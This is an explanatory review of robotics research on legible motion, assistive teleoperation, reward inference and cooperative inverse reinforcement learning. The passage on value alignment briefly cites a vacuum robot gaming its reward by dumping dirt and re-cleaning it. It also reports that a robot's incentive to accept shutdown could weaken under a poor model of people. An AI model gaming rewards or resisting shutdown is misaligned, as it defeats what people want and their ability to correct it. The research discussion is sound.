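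Someone meeting a robot in a hallway may care more about which side it will pass on than where it is going. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) therefore compares robots that signal their destination with robots that signal their passing side, including some that adapt to the person's reaction.

Legible motion can take longer even when it helps. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), where a robot helps a person control it, legible motion reduced people's control effort by 27 percent but made the task take 12 percent longer.

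## From showing a robot's goal to learning a person's

The model that predicts what an observer will infer from a robot's motion can also help a robot infer what a person wants. Dragan uses it this way for assistive teleoperation. The operator's input replaces the robot's trajectory, and the calculation is otherwise the same.

Once the robot has a guess, it needs a rule for how much to help. Dragan blends two arm positions:

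(1 − α)U + αP.

U is the position the operator's input specifies, and P is the one the robot would choose if its guess were right. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share of control. Dragan argues that α should depend on how confident the robot is in its guess. She proves that blending can't leave the arm stuck unless the robot exactly cancels out every possible input.

Earlier studies had produced conflicting results about how much help people want. In one, users preferred to click on a goal and leave the rest to the robot, while in another they preferred manual control. Dragan suspected that the preference depends on how hard the task is and whether the robot has guessed the user's goal correctly.

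Dragan asked eight students to steer a robot arm with body movements picked up by a tracking system. Their target was always the farther of two objects. "Timid" assistance increased with the robot's confidence in its prediction of the target but never took over completely, while "aggressive" assistance took over as soon as confidence passed a threshold. The robot predicted the correct object from the start in half the tasks, and in the rest it predicted the nearer one until the operator had steered close enough to the target.

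A wrong guess added about 30 seconds to a task. On hard tasks with a correct guess, every operator was faster with aggressive help. On easy ones, the two modes took about the same time and opinions were split. Aggressive help was slower on average, but the robot guessed wrong far more often than a useful assistant would. Dragan estimates that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot guessed wrong less than about 16 percent of the time. That figure is only a rough guide because the study had eight participants.

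The study also provides little evidence about the Bayesian model, because Dragan replaced it with a simpler rule that always picks the nearest object. This let her control when the robot was wrong.

Speed only partly explained which kind of help people preferred. Some liked timid help even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the arm without realizing it had taken over, because it was doing what they intended. Dragan concludes that operators also need to be able to tell what the robot is trying to do.

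### Showing the operator what the robot believes

*Legible Shared Autonomy* addresses that problem by combining the two uses of the model. The robot infers the operator's goal, then moves in a way that shows which goal it has inferred. For each possible movement, it compares the probability that an operator would make it if they wanted the inferred object with the probability that they would make it if they wanted the most easily confused alternative. It then balances this comparison against progress toward the object.

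In a simulation with 20 people, two targets lay in almost the same direction. The researchers paused each trial halfway and asked participants whether the robot had understood their goal. With ordinary assistance, participants said yes in 38 percent of trials and correctly named the robot's inferred goal in 54 percent, barely better than guessing. With moderately legible assistance, both figures were 96 percent, and with highly legible assistance, both were 99 percent.

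People rated the highly legible motion as more intuitive than the moderately legible motion, but scored the two almost the same for collaboration. Some found the highly legible motion too assertive.

The researchers didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, which is the case that slowed Dragan's operators the most. Clearer motion might help an operator notice a mistake sooner. But this robot also takes more control as it becomes more confident and gets closer to its target, so the mistake could be harder to correct. Both of the study's experiments used only two targets, and how well the method would work on a cluttered table is an open question.

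### From a goal to a reward function

Which bottle someone wants is only a small part of what they want from a robot. They may also care how fast the arm moves, how close it comes to their face, or whether it spills anything. Dragan's research at the University of California, Berkeley, therefore replaces the unknown goal with an unknown reward function, a numerical statement of what someone wants.

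Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, writes the assumption about people as

P(u | θ) ∝ exp(R(u; θ)).

Here u is the person's actions, θ is what they want, and R is the total reward those actions earn if θ is right. This is the noisily rational model again, with reward in place of negative cost. Bayes' rule turns each observed action into evidence about θ. If θ can only be one of a few objects on a table, the calculation becomes the goal inference used in teleoperation.

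Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, were already using exponential models of people in 2007 and 2008, so the shared formula alone doesn't show that the Berkeley research grew out of the thesis. Dragan's 2017 paper is better evidence of a connection. In it, she presents legible motion as an earlier version of the same problem, in which the hidden quantity is the robot's goal, and includes the teleoperation work as a case of inferring a person's goal. But she says she recognized this common framework in retrospect, so the paper doesn't show that she had planned the later research from the start.

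The practical reason for learning a person's goal is that people are bad at writing down what they want. A vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt could earn the most reward by repeatedly dumping out and cleaning up the same dirt. Value alignment means making a robot pursue what people actually want, even when they have stated it badly. Dragan proposes that a robot should be uncertain about its objective and treat what people do as evidence about it.

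Besides demonstrations, that evidence can include a person pushing the arm away from a laptop, choosing between two movements, or telling the robot to stop. In the 2017 paper, Dragan also treats a reward function written by a designer as evidence, since the designer probably had only certain situations in mind. She reports a proof that a robot has an incentive to accept a shutdown order when it treats the order as useful information about its objective. A poor model of the person could weaken that incentive.

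### Paperclips and staples

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models value alignment as a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) helped fund the work.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" raises two objections to having a robot watch people and copy their reward function. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee shouldn't end up wanting coffee for itself, so the paper gives the robot the fixed aim of serving the person. Second, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act efficiently, but someone who knows a robot is learning may want to teach it.

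In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly more. If only her own turn counted, she should make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that assumes she is acting efficiently learns only that she prefers staples, possibly strongly, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her turn is worth 1, and the robot responds with 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

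The same comparison works for other preferences. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to a total value of 51. Making one of each is therefore better when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. A person who considered only her own turn would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The person accepts a slightly worse result now so that the robot will draw a better conclusion, much as a legible arm takes a longer path to help an observer infer its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Dragan and Srinivasa's 2013 planner and call their own method for generating demonstrations "analogous" to it. But the legibility planner is scored directly on how clear its motion is, while neither player in the game is rewarded for clarity. Teaching helps only by improving what the robot does later.

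They then tested the idea in simulation, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions on a grid. In one example, an efficient demonstrator went straight to the best location and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator trying to teach visited both good areas. Across the 500 cases, the teaching demonstrations led the robot to choose better actions. This shows that teaching can help, but because both players were computer models, it doesn't show that people teach this way.

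A further simulation gives a practical reason to assume that people are noisily rational. The robot did best when its model of the demonstrator allowed for some mistakes, but not too many. It learned nothing from the demonstration if the model treated behavior as random. If the model assumed perfect behavior, many different reward functions predicted exactly the same path, so the demonstrator could not show which was right.

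The best strategies for this game assume that the person and the robot can coordinate perfectly in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Solving the game also takes a lot of computation. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced that computation exponentially and removed the requirement that the human be rational. In the larger problems they solved, the simulated human still taught, and the robot did better when it interpreted the human's behavior as teaching. Their method can use other models of human behavior, but someone still has to supply the model.

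### Showing people what a robot is optimizing

A robot's reward function can be hidden from a person, as well as the other way around. A passenger in a self-driving car may not know whether it will speed up to merge ahead of another car or brake and merge behind. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) looked for examples that would teach people how a car makes such choices.

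Their simulated car's reward function balanced distance from another car against acceleration, changes in speed, turning and progress toward the goal. The car always drove optimally for that function, so the researchers chose which situations to show. A passenger learns much more from a tight merge than from an empty road, where a cautious car and an aggressive one behave alike.

To choose the examples, the researchers needed a model of how people learn from them. A perfect learner would rule out every reward function that didn't predict the car's exact path, and could identify the right one from a single example. The researchers compared this learner with more tolerant ones. Some rule out a reward function only when its best path is far enough from the one they saw, while others just consider it less likely. The researchers also tried different measures of distance: the difference in reward,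 the physical distance between the paths, and whether the car used the same general strategy.

The researchers recruited 191 people online, and 161 passed an attention check. Each person watched examples chosen under one model, then picked which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations and rated their confidence. People did best when the examples came from the model that compares physical distance and rules out reward functions whose paths are too far away, and significantly better than people taught with the perfect-learner model (p = .025). But the researchers selected this model because it had the best results in the same experiment, so the comparison looks stronger than it is.

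The result raises doubts about the noisily rational model, which is mathematically the same as the version that compares rewards and never completely rules anything out. The reward-based models did worst of the three kinds, although the differences were only marginally significant (p = .07). Huang and colleagues suggest that people may judge whether a path looks like what they would expect, rather than calculate its reward. If so, a robot could have the right reward function and still choose the wrong examples to explain it.

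Even the best model's examples didn't significantly outperform a typical random set. People who had seen the car merge in front, but never behind, tended to assume it would always merge in front. After the researchers added examples to cover every strategy, the method beat random examples (p = .049), though this p-value wasn't corrected for the number of comparisons. Randomly chosen examples that covered every strategy didn't produce a significant improvement.

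The noisily rational model did better in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018). In that paper, the person knows the overall task and needs to work out the order in which the robot will do its parts. If the robot has to visit five places, the first stop on the shortest route may leave several likely orders for the rest. The planner instead chooses a first stop that makes the remaining order easy to guess. The researchers define this property as a generalization of predictability, which connects it to Dragan's earlier work.

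In an online test with 200 people, the model's estimates of how often they would guess the remaining order correlated strongly with how often they did (r = .87). In person, 12 of 14 participants preferred the robot whose first move clarified the rest to one that took the shortest route. The task favored the model because everyone could see the places on a flat surface and had practiced finding the quickest route. When the robot chose its first two moves to make the later ones easier to predict, people predicted it well, but some found those first moves confusing and frustrating.

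Cars can also influence people without a separate objective for communication. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues gave a car a model of how a human driver would respond to it. The car learned to merge ahead of someone who would slow down, and to back up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. It backed up because the predicted response improved its reward, though a person might read the movement as a polite signal.

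Sadigh and colleagues assume that drivers are noisily optimal, but during planning they approximate a driver's response with the single best one. Their user study suggests that this approximation was good enough to produce the intended reactions. The learned reward function still may not have captured what the drivers wanted, since a model can correctly predict that a driver will brake but misrepresent why. The car's planner resembles legible motion in its method, but it never explicitly models communication.

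### When people aren't noisily rational

Dragan's group didn't always assume that people plan well. In the 2017 paper, Dragan describes a study in which robots handed objects to people, who often chose the grip that was most comfortable at that moment, even if it would be awkward when they put the object down. The robot could compensate by offering the object so that the comfortable grip also worked later. This approach still assumes that people choose what is best for them, but that they consider only the next step.

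Teaching is a more direct problem for reward inference. A gymnastics coach exaggerates a movement that a competitor would perform efficiently, so a robot that assumes the coach is simply performing the movement could infer the wrong reward. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) found that the obvious solution, having the robot expect teaching, can make its inferences worse.

They call a person "literal" if they simply do the task, in a noisily rational way, and "pedagogic" if they choose actions that teach. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal person and robot, H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones, and U for the payoff they share. Then

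U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is by definition the best response to a teacher. The second holds because a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to a literal person. So it is safer for the robot to mistake a teacher for someone who is just doing the task than the other way round.

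Milli and Dragan checked whether this held for real people using data from an earlier experiment with 60 participants. The participants moved through a grid toward a goal worth ten points, crossing tiles of three colors. Each color was either safe or deducted two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants only collected points. Others knew that another person would learn from their route and that their own bonus would depend on the learner's score.

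As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, contrary to the predicted ranking. This difference wasn't statistically significant, so the data don't show that a literal robot is always better. Still, the pedagogic robot's expected advantage didn't appear, even though researchers had tuned its model of teachers to this kind of data.

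One reason is that people asked to teach didn't all do so in the same way. The literal model described about 30 percent of them better than the pedagogic model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real people must have differed from the model in other ways too.

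Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's actions more accurately didn't help. Milli and Dragan explain why with a small example. Suppose nine people each want either A or B, and can take one of three actions. Of the three who want A, two take action 1 and one takes action 2. Of the six who want B, two take action 2 and four take action 3.

One model matches these proportions exactly. Another wrongly predicts that people who want B will usually take action 2. The first model makes the observed actions four times as likely, so it is the better predictor. But if the robot starts out treating A and B as equally likely, the first model leaves it undecided whenever it sees action 2. The second gives B a probability of two-thirds, which is correct for this group. Multiplying together the probabilities that each model gives to what the nine people really wanted yields 1/8 for the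 accurate model and 4/27, or about 0.15, for the inaccurate one. (The paper prints the second figure as 8/81, which would reverse the conclusion, but its own data give 4/27.)

The inaccurate model gives the better inference here because its error cancels out the robot's false assumption that A and B are equally common, when B is twice as common in the data. With the right starting probabilities, the accurate model would also give B two-thirds. The example proves that a model can predict better and still infer worse, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

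The results favor the noisily rational model over a single, more elaborate alternative, at least when a designer doesn't know whether people are teaching, but they don't show that the model describes people accurately. Milli and Dragan warn that learning objectives from behavior could replace the problem of specifying what a robot should do with the equally difficult problem of specifying how people behave. They also suggest making robots easier for people to teach, even if that means making the robots simpler.
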